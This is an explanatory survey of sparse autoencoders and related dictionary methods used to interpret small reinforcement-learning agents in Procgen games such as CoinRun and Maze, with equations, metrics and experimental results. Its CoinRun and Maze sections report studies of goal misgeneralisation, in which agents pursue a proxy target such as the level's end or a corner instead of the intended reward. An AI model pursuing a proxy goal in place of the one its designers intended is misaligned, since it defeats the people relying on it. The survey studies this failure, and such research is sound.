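# Sparse autoencoders on small reinforcement-learning agents in Procgen games, mazes and gridworlds

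## How a sparse autoencoder is applied to a small game-playing agent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that reconstructs another network's internal activity from learned directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each direction will represent one thing a person can name, such as a wall, a key or an upcoming left turn. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces SAEs to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

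Researchers have applied most recent sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models, and a handful to small agents that learned by trial and error to play simple video games, such as one where the agent walks through a maze to a piece of cheese. These agents seem well suited to the method because the experimenter knows every object on the screen, can rebuild a level at will, and can see at once whether an edit to the network changes where the agent goes. The published work includes only one master's thesis, one appendix, one student paper and a few contrasting studies. The main open question is whether an SAE shows anything about such an agent that the network's own units did not already show.

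### The policy, the games and the networks

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes so as to receive more of them. The part that acts is the policy, a trained network that maps what the agent observes to a choice of action. Training adjusts its weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

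where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes late rewards count for less. Nothing in this objective mentions walls or cheese. If the network represents either, it does so because that helped to earn reward. To find out, a researcher lets the policy play and records its activations; one such run is a rollout.

Many of the agents are trained on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). "Procedural generation" means that a program creates each level at random. In every game, the policy receives a 64×64 colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions. In Maze, a mouse looks for the only piece of cheese in a maze that ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. In Heist, the player collects keys scattered around a maze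 to open the matching coloured locks and reach a gem. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player runs right, past saws, enemies and chasms, to reach a coin.

The random levels matter for interpretation because an agent that does well on new levels has probably learned to recognise objects, while one that has memorised a route may not have. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit badly to small sets of levels, and that it could take as many as 10,000 training levels to close the performance gap between familiar and new ones.

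Agents for these games usually use a convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies dozens of small filters at every position of an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The values in a channel form its activation map, which a person can compare with the game screen.

Procgen's default network is named after IMPALA, a training method in which many copies of the agent play while a central learner updates the weights. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on a small network and on a larger one with 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters. The larger network is now also used with other training methods. *PlayTrain* (2026), for example, trains it on all 16 Procgen games with both IMPALA and the more common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). The network has three blocks, each with one convolution, a pooling step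 that halves the grid, and two residual units, which are pairs of convolutions whose output is added to their input. The number of channels varies from study to study. In the Maze policy studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the second block produces 128 channels on a 16×16 grid, or 32,768 numbers per frame.

A reduced version keeps five of the 15 convolutional layers and drops the residual connections, so all information must pass through every layer. Its first layer has 16 channels and the other four have 32. Three pooling steps shrink the grid from 64×64 to 8×8 before the last convolution, and fully connected layers turn the result into action probabilities. The master's thesis on Heist, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, used this kind of network because it leaves fewer layers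 to analyse. However, the reduced network did not learn the game from the usual few hundred fixed levels and needed an unlimited supply, whereas the full one can learn from a limited set. Findings about the reduced agent may therefore not apply to the full one.

Both of these networks choose each action from the current frame alone. A recurrent policy also carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The typical design, described by Espeholt and colleagues, puts an LSTM (long short-term memory, a layer with learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites) between the convolutions and the output. Agents hardly need recurrence in standard Procgen games; Cobbe and colleagues report about the same performance with and without it.

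Sokoban is a gridworld puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a policy for it using a stack of convolutional LSTMs, whose hidden state keeps the board's spatial layout. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the network as three layers of 32 channels each, run three times per move for a total of nine layers of computation. Each channel has an activation map, but the value at a square depends on earlier frames as well as the current one, so it can record what the agent is about to do there.

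### Superposition

The simplest way to interpret a layer is to look at its channels one by one. This works if each channel responds to one feature, meaning here a property of the game or of the agent's plan. It often fails because single units in both artificial and biological networks respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

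One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it on purpose in a very small network. The network squeezes a list of features $f$ through a narrow layer with weights $W$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

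where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and a layer of two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features occurred. When all were present all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

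The pentagon shows that packing features this way works only as long as they seldom occur together. Its five arrows have length 1 and are spaced 72° apart, so each overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and with the other two by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If one feature is present with value 1, its neighbours read 0.31 and the others read −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are present, each reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so the ReLU sets both to zero. The feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, although it is absent.

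Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for the directions that have a clear meaning in this kind of layer, where no single unit has one.

### The equations

Let $x$ be a vector of $n$ activations. The SAE first encodes it as a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries and then decodes that back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

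Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Each latent has one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ as its direction, and the $m$ columns together are the dictionary. The ratio $m/n$ is the expansion factor. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i| .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' values and so drives most of them to zero on any one input; a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of active latents, but that count has no usable gradient. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a study of networks trained on chess and Othello games, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe L1 as the tractable substitute. They note that it also shrinks the latents that should be active, so their values come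 out too small.

An SAE could also reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by making every $z_i$ tiny and every direction long. To prevent this, Karvonen and colleagues fix the length of each direction at 1. Other implementations multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction before computing the penalty.

The Top-K variant does without the penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero:

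$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big).$$

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) present this form in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* and note how common it has become. It sets the sparsity directly and removes the cause of the shrinkage, but it uses the same number of latents, $K$, for a patch of bare floor as for a crowded corner of the level.

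### One position at a time

A language model produces one activation vector per word or word fragment, and the SAE takes that vector as input. A convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors, one per position. Flattening the grid into one long vector would force the SAE to learn "key at the top left" and "key at the bottom right" separately. The usual solution is to treat each grid position as a separate example. This method comes from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), which applied it to an image classifier. The SAE takes the vector of channel values at one position and uses the same weights at every position, an operation known as a 1×1 convolution. Its output is a stack of grids, one per latent, so each latent has an activation map that can be viewed beside those of the channels.

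Gorton sampled ten positions from each training image and used expansion factors between 2 and 8. Most positions in a photograph show plain background and produce small activations, so the sampling favoured positions with large activations. Researchers already knew of a family of units in this network that respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles had no known unit. Gorton found latents for several of these angles. One unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations split into two latents with one orientation each, plus a third that still responded to both and grew weaker as the L1 penalty rose. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count.

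A later study makes this result somewhat less impressive. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined the same curve units with a method that allows one feature to have several dimensions, and found a single connected ring covering all orientations. On this account, the original units and Gorton's latents each represent parts of one continuous quantity, and an SAE that "fills a gap" has just divided the ring at a different place. Games also contain continuous quantities, such as the distance to a goal.

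The last convolutional layer of the agent's reduced network has 32 channels on an 8×8 grid, so one frame gives 64 training vectors of 32 numbers each, one for each grid position. With an expansion factor of 4, the SAE has 128 latents and a little over 8,000 weights, and it turns each frame into 128 maps of 8×8. A thousand frames give 64,000 vectors, which seems like plenty for such a small model.

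But those vectors are very far from independent. Each position in that layer draws on a patch of the image 78 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole frame, and the next position's patch is shifted by only 8 pixels. Consecutive frames are also similar, since the agent moves a little and nearly everything else stays put. A rollout of 100 steps yields 6,400 vectors, but they all come from a single maze, with the same layout and one piece of cheese. The number of different levels is therefore a better measure of the dataset's size than the number of vectors, and a fair test set needs frames from levels that the SAE has not seen.

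Because the SAE processes one position at a time, it cannot combine information from two distant positions into one latent. It can detect a relation between the agent and a distant key only if the policy's own layers have already encoded that relation in the channels at a single position.

### What the studies measure

Variance explained measures how well the reconstruction matches the original:

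$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation and the sums over the test data. A value near 1 is less impressive than it looks. An SAE with 64 latents can copy a layer of 32 channels perfectly, with one latent for the positive values of each channel and one for the negative values, and nobody would be any wiser. The figure means something only next to L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Good reconstruction with an L0 of 5 says that a few directions suffice at each position. With an L0 of 30 out of 32 dimensions it says next to nothing.

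Dead latents are those that never activate on the test data, so their number shows how much of the dictionary goes unused. A high number may mean that training went badly or that the layer holds fewer separate features than the dictionary has room for, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Another way to test the SAE is to replace the layer's activations with its reconstruction while the policy plays, then compare the return (the total reward of an episode) with the usual one. This is patching, which means overwriting chosen activations during a rollout to see how behaviour changes, applied to the whole layer. In the Heist thesis, the agent kept 99.6% of its performance with one layer replaced and 102% with another. A reconstruction cannot add information about the game, so the excess over 100% is most likely chance variation between runs.

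Scores further down the scale need more care, because a policy that sees nothing also earns something. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on blanked-out images and list what they scored on the easy levels: 5 out of 10 in Maze and CoinRun, 3.5 out of 10 in Heist. An SAE that kept half of the return in Maze might thus have kept nothing of use. Subtracting this floor $R_{\min}$, as their normalised return does, puts it right:

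$$R_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

None of these numbers says what a latent stands for. For that, one treats the latent as a detector of a labelled property, say "there is a key here". Precision is the share of its activations that are correct. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on an agent that plays a rule-guessing game, writes it for latent $j$ and property $c$ as $P(c = 1 \mid z_j > 0)$. Recall turns this around and gives the share of true cases that the latent catches, $P(z_j > 0 \mid c = 1)$. F1 combines the two:

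$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a latent is active at 10 positions, 8 of which hold a key, and the test frames contain 16 keys in all. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Accuracy would be misleading here because most positions hold no key, so even a latent that never activates would be correct at nearly every position. The scores also depend on the threshold for counting a latent as active. Karvonen and colleagues set this threshold as a fraction of the latent's highest value, try fractions from 0 to 0.9, and report the best result. They acknowledge that this kind of scoring finds only what the researcher thought to label.

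A latent's F1 score means little without a comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues computed the same score for single channels and for probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels to read a named property from activations. If a channel scores as well as the best latent, the SAE has added nothing on that property. Peng and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for SAEs, because simpler methods tend to do better when someone can name the property in advance, and the strength of SAEs is finding properties nobody had listed. That defence is reasonable for language models but harder to apply to Maze, where a complete list of the objects on the screen has only three or four entries and an SAE would have to find something in the agent's plan instead.

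### Grounds for doubt

The main reason to use an SAE is superposition, and a small agent may not have much of it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) assumes that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. That is plausible for a large robot controller that takes instructions in words. But Heist has only about ten kinds of thing on the screen (three keys, three locks, the gem, the player, wall and floor), and the reduced network has 32 channels to represent them.

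Theory also suggests that the features that matter most in a game are the least likely to share a direction. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent or important features tend to get their own directions, while rare and unimportant ones are packed together. A key that the agent must fetch to earn any reward is clearly important. The activation function in a convolutional network also acts on each channel separately, which, as Elhage and colleagues explain, encourages features to line up with channels. And in the Maze policy, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that all track the goal, which would be odd if the layer were short of room.

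The argument is not conclusive. Most objects are absent from any given position most of the time, and this rarity favours superposition. Procgen also varies its backgrounds and sprites, and a policy may represent routes, distances and intentions, which a list of objects would leave out. How many features a 32-channel layer holds is an empirical question, and an SAE that finds nothing beyond the channels is evidence about the answer.

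The data is also a worry, because activations come from rollouts, which contain only the situations that the policy itself brings about. A competent agent seldom enters dead ends or picks up keys in a strange order. The game can add other regularities. During the training of the Maze policy, for example, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 corner. In rollouts from those levels, "cheese" and "top right corner" nearly always occur together, so nothing pushes an SAE to learn a separate feature for each.

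The L1 penalty can also lead an SAE to merge features that always occur together. Suppose two such features each have value 1 and lie along directions at right angles. Two latents would reconstruct them with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with the single latent. If the features are the cheese and the corner where it always sits, a person looking at that latent's activation map could call it either a cheese detector or a corner detector. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) makes a related point about robots. A policy's representations need not form clean abstractions, so researchers should not assume that an SAE will find perfectly separate ones. In a game, researchers can at least separate the two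 features by building levels with the cheese somewhere else, although the policy is then playing in situations it wasn't trained on.

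## CoinRun: an earlier kind of dictionary, and a goal the agent may not represent

CoinRun has the same confound as the Maze levels with the cheese in the corner. According to OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, each level has a single coin, at the end, and collecting it is the only source of reward. An agent that heads right and survives therefore earns as much as one that looks for the coin. An early attempt to break a CoinRun agent's activations into named parts found a component for the coin. Later experiments suggest that agents trained this way do not pursue the coin, and may not represent it in the part of the network that selects their actions.

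*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, is apparently the first dictionary-style decomposition of an agent from the Procgen family. They used the original CoinRun, which, unlike the Procgen version, shows the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as two grey squares in the top left corner of the frame. They trained a reduced network with five convolutional layers for about two billion time steps. Its actor output gives the action probabilities, and its critic output, or value function, estimates the chance that the agent will complete the level, discounted for time. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

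### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third convolutional layer because they found the other layers much harder to interpret. It has 32 channels on a 32×32 grid, so each frame gives 1,024 vectors of 32 numbers. They sampled a few thousand frames and stacked the vectors into a matrix $A$, with one row per position per frame and one column per channel. The ReLU has already removed any negative values. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, whose product comes close to $A$:

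$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert^2 .$$

With $k$ components, $V$ has 32 rows and $k$ columns. Each column is a component, a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each component at one position.

No formula gives the best pair directly. A common algorithm starts from random positive numbers and improves one matrix while holding the other fixed:

$$U \leftarrow U \odot \frac{AV}{UV^{\top}V}, \qquad V \leftarrow V \odot \frac{A^{\top}U}{VU^{\top}U},$$

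where $\odot$ and the fraction bar work entry by entry. Roughly speaking, the ratio is above 1 where the reconstruction falls short and below 1 where it overshoots. Multiplying by it can never turn an entry negative.

Because negative numbers aren't allowed, components can only be added together. Suppose there are three channels and two components, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Adding one unit of each gives (2, 2, 3). The vector (2, 0, 0) can't be made, because the first component also adds to the second channel and nothing can subtract that amount.

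*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats NMF and SAEs as two ways of solving the same dictionary-learning problem. NMF solves for the rows of $U$, so it has to solve again, with $V$ fixed, for each new frame. An SAE trains an encoder to compute these rows and can run it on new frames. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites this ability to handle unseen data and training by gradient descent as reasons for the recent interest in SAEs.

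For a small agent, the number of components matters more. Hilton and colleagues displayed 16 components for the 32 channels, while an SAE with an expansion factor of 4 would have 128 latents. If the layer holds more features than channels, an NMF with fewer components than channels cannot give every feature its own direction. Using 32 components would not help, because NMF could then reproduce $A$ perfectly by making each channel its own component.

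In practice, most NMF components put nearly all their weight on one channel, so NMF mainly selected the relevant channels. This fits the suspicion that small agents keep their important features on separate channels, but it is weak evidence because NMF could not have uncovered much superposition if there had been any.

### What the components responded to

Hilton and colleagues labeled each component by looking at the image patches where it was most active. The 16 labels include the coin, a buzzsaw, a step, long and short walls, the edges of boxes, and "agent or enemy moving right". Several components respond to the ends of platforms. Others have mixed labels, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen".

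The coin component also responds to the grey square in the top left when the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so the location of the activation distinguishes the two meanings. A latent in a per-position SAE could likewise mean one thing in a corner and another elsewhere.

The examples that activate a component most strongly can also mislead. Hilton later cited the component labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Its top examples all contain a buzzsaw, but during play it often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw near them. Even a small weight on an object can put that object in most of a component's top examples, because the extra weight pushes those cases to the top. Anyone who labels SAE latents from their strongest activations runs the same risk.

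A component can respond to an object without affecting anything the network does. Hilton and colleagues therefore also measured attribution, the share of an output that each activation accounts for. If $a$ is the layer's activations and $F$ is the part of the network that turns them into a value estimate, the attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha .$$

The entries add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. The method integrates the slope along the path from 0 to $a$ because the slope at $a$ alone can be misleading. For example, if $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$ and $a = 2$, the slope at $a$ is zero, although the activation accounts for the whole output. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

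They then separated the attributions into positive and negative parts and ran NMF on the result. In one example, the four components corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The method also works for action probabilities, but the published analysis concentrates on the critic.

The coin component contributes to some of the critic's mistakes. In one frame, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin.

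### Edits that hide an object

The best evidence for the components comes from editing the network. For a component with direction $v$, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which removes whatever lies along $v$ before the next layer uses it. Because the directions lay so close to single channels, this was nearly the same as disconnecting one channel. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted the percentage that ended in failure, by cause:

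| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw component removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The first edit made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and did not affect other deaths. The second edit was slightly less selective, because it also raised the number of levels in which enemies moving right killed the agent, from 12 to 97. This may be because enemies can change direction.

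Neither edit made the agent fully blind. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent died on them in 32.2% of levels, so removing the component had only about 39% of that effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to around half before other abilities suffered. The network evidently has other ways to detect a buzzsaw, so a dictionary with one "buzzsaw" entry would describe it incompletely.

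They published no such edit for the coin. The evidence that the coin component matters is attribution to the critic, which does not choose the actions.

### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the components that Hilton and colleagues could interpret detected objects. In earlier layers they found what looked like memorised colour patterns, and in later layers they found mixtures they could not decipher. They proposed that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at that level. If the data varies too little, the network can memorise it instead of learning a general feature. The claim that enough variety produces interpretable features is looser, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

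To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers, who were not told the number, judged what share of the features made sense. The percentages below are averages over the two networks and, for the judgements, both researchers:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.8–52.5 |
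| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.3–22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10.0–21.3 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.8–45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.8–90.0 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75.0–90.0 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70.0–96.3 |

The trend is strong, but the measurement is rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The researchers could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a network that has memorised its levels produces a smoother value curve. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

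The coin is always at the end of the level during training, while almost everything else varies. If the hypothesis is right, training therefore does little to make the network form a feature for the coin that is separate from the end of the level.

### When the coin moves

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what such an agent does when the coin is not at the end of the level. They trained a non-recurrent IMPALA-style network on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million time steps, then ran it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent mostly ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

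This is now usually called goal misgeneralisation. Outside its training conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them for a different goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe it with two reward functions: the intended $R$, which rewards getting the coin, and a substitute $R'$, which rewards getting to the right-hand end. On the training levels, the agent's policy is close to the best policy for both. On the new levels, it stays close to the best policy for $R'$ but not to the best one for $R$.

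An agent that runs past coins still picks up many by accident. Armstrong and colleagues tested their trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected 59.13% of them. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected 55.50%. The researchers attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Without the script for comparison, a success rate near 60% could easily be mistaken for a sign of an imperfect interest in coins.

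Very little variety in coin placement is enough to change the result. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and the share of runs that missed the coin and reached the end fell as the percentage rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with the coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent went for coins anywhere in a level. The failure therefore comes from the training data, and the network can learn about coins.

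Even an agent that does pursue objects may not represent them as a person would. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, and it nearly always chose the star. However, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of goals in 8×8 mazes and found that shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did. A feature labelled "gem" may respond to yellow rather than to gems, and levels that contain only yellow gems cannot distinguish the two.

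### Does the network represent the coin?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied how a CoinRun agent could ask for help, and came to doubt that the agent even registered the coin, let alone pursued it. They had trained this agent with the coin at the end of the level. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, served as the expert.

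In their most informative experiment, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper chose either the original agent's action or an expert's. One helper received the raw image, and the other received the activations of the original agent's penultimate layer, the last stage before its output. Both worked very well, but they used the expert in different situations. The helper with the image used the expert's action on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the activations used it on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to do so mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

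An anomaly detector gave a similar result. They fitted it to the same layer's activations on ordinary levels, so a coin in the middle of a level should have looked unusual. They found no connection between when such a coin appeared and when the detector asked for help.

This evidence is indirect. A helper that can succeed by detecting ledges gains little from learning about coins, even if its input contains them. Its call rates also differ with the coin's presence, so the activations contain at least some information correlated with the coin. Ledges don't fully explain the direction of the difference, since a helper that calls at ledges might be expected to call more often when a coin is present. A probe trained to read "coin in view" from the layer would have been a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues did not train one.

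Their conclusion seems to contradict the coin component found in Hilton's network in 2020, but a network can have a component that detects coins without having the coin as its goal. When Koch and Langosco's group ran that published network on levels with moved coins, the agent also ran past them to the end.

The choice of layer probably explains much of the rest of the difference. Hilton and colleagues examined an early layer that locates objects on a grid. Trinh and colleagues examined one near the output, which needs to keep only information relevant to the next action and the value estimate. A network could detect the coin early and discard that information before the later layer.

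Hilton's attributions are also hard to interpret because they explain the critic's value estimates on ordinary levels, where the coin and the final wall appear together. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. A positive attribution to the coin may only mean that the critic uses it as a sign that the end is near.

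When Koch and Langosco's group repeated the analysis with moved coins, the coin generally lost its positive attribution, and no component detected it regardless of its surroundings. Hilton pointed out that the levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey speed squares, so they differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. Hilton also noted that the group had used the altered levels both to choose the components and to measure their attribution, so a coin component might have existed but not been selected.

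Architecture and length of training may also contribute. Hilton and colleagues designed the reduced network so that object detectors would gather in one layer, and trained it for ten times as many steps as Koch and colleagues used. In the larger network, Koch and colleagues found large attribution from the critic to the end wall and only occasional attribution to the coin, though they could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

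An SAE's latents $z$ depend only on the activations $x$, so if a layer's activations are the same with and without a coin, the latents are too, whatever the expansion factor or sparsity. No dictionary can therefore recover a goal feature that the policy never formed. In practice, the more likely mistake is probably to find a clean "coin" latent with an SAE on an early layer and take it for the agent's goal. To rule that out, a researcher has to move the coin or edit the latent and see whether the agent changes course. The goal-tracking channels of the Maze policy have passed a test of this kind.

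No one appears to have published an SAE trained on a CoinRun policy. Koch and colleagues' series of agents, trained with the coin placed randomly in 0% to 10% of levels, would suit one well. If an SAE can reveal a goal, a latent that both detects the coin and steers the agent should appear at about the point in the series where the agents start pursuing the coin.

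## Maze: eleven channels that track the goal

Mini and colleagues identified single channels in a Maze agent by eye and showed that editing them can change whether the agent goes for the cheese. The coin component in CoinRun lacked this important kind of evidence. Anyone who trains an SAE on the Maze network can compare its latents with those channels.

The network comes from the group that moved the coins in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they found that a Maze agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went there, ignoring the cheese, when it was put elsewhere. They also trained 15 networks, one for each *n* from 1 to 15, with the cheese somewhere in the top right *n*×*n* squares. Each network trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the one with *n* = 5, which has 3.5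 million parameters.

Mini and colleagues found that the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs with the cheese outside its training area. Every maze had a decision square, the fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top right corner. A logistic regression correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

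The role of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps affects the reward. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent responds to cheese that looks close. The evidence for this is weak, because the two distances from the fork have a correlation of 0.89 and dropping straight-line distance lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. In four of the 13 networks they compared, its coefficient was zero or had the opposite sign. Their broader conclusion, that the agent pursues different goals in different mazes, is better supported. An SAE on this network should therefore have at least two goals to find, the cheese and the corner.

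### Finding and testing the channels

Mini and colleagues recorded activations about halfway through the network, after the first residual unit of the second block, where each of the 128 channels covers the maze with a 16×16 grid. They put the cheese in different places in the same maze and looked at the activation maps. In channel 55, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. They saw the same in channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They set no numerical threshold, so someone else might have picked more or fewer channels.

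A channel can track the cheese without affecting the agent's actions, so the researchers tested the eleven channels by patching them. They ran the policy on a second maze, copied the channels' values into a run on the first, and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, those values changed the action in 11% of cases, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed it in 40%. The second figure wasn't expected to reach 100%, because the agent often needs to make the same turn at the decision square to reach either cheese location.

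Another version of the test included a control. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes, and repeated the procedure with eleven channels drawn at random from the rest:

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven goal-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

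The location of the other maze's cheese mattered only for the goal-tracking channels. But about 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so these channels probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues concede that the numbers are weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence the agent in general.

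### Moving the goal by hand

The most striking result came from a much smaller edit, in which Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square. The agent often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese, although the other 32,767 activations in the layer were unchanged. The activation at the cheese is usually about 0.6, so the edited value was roughly nine times the usual one. They had tuned this value on one maze.

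To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and computed the normalised path probability:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy makes the correct move at step $i$ of the direct route to the target, which is $t$ steps long. There is only one such route, because these mazes have no loops. Taking the $t$-th root makes short and long routes comparable, but it also makes the scores look generous. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.65 scores 0.65, yet it completes a ten-step route without a slip only 1.3% of the time.

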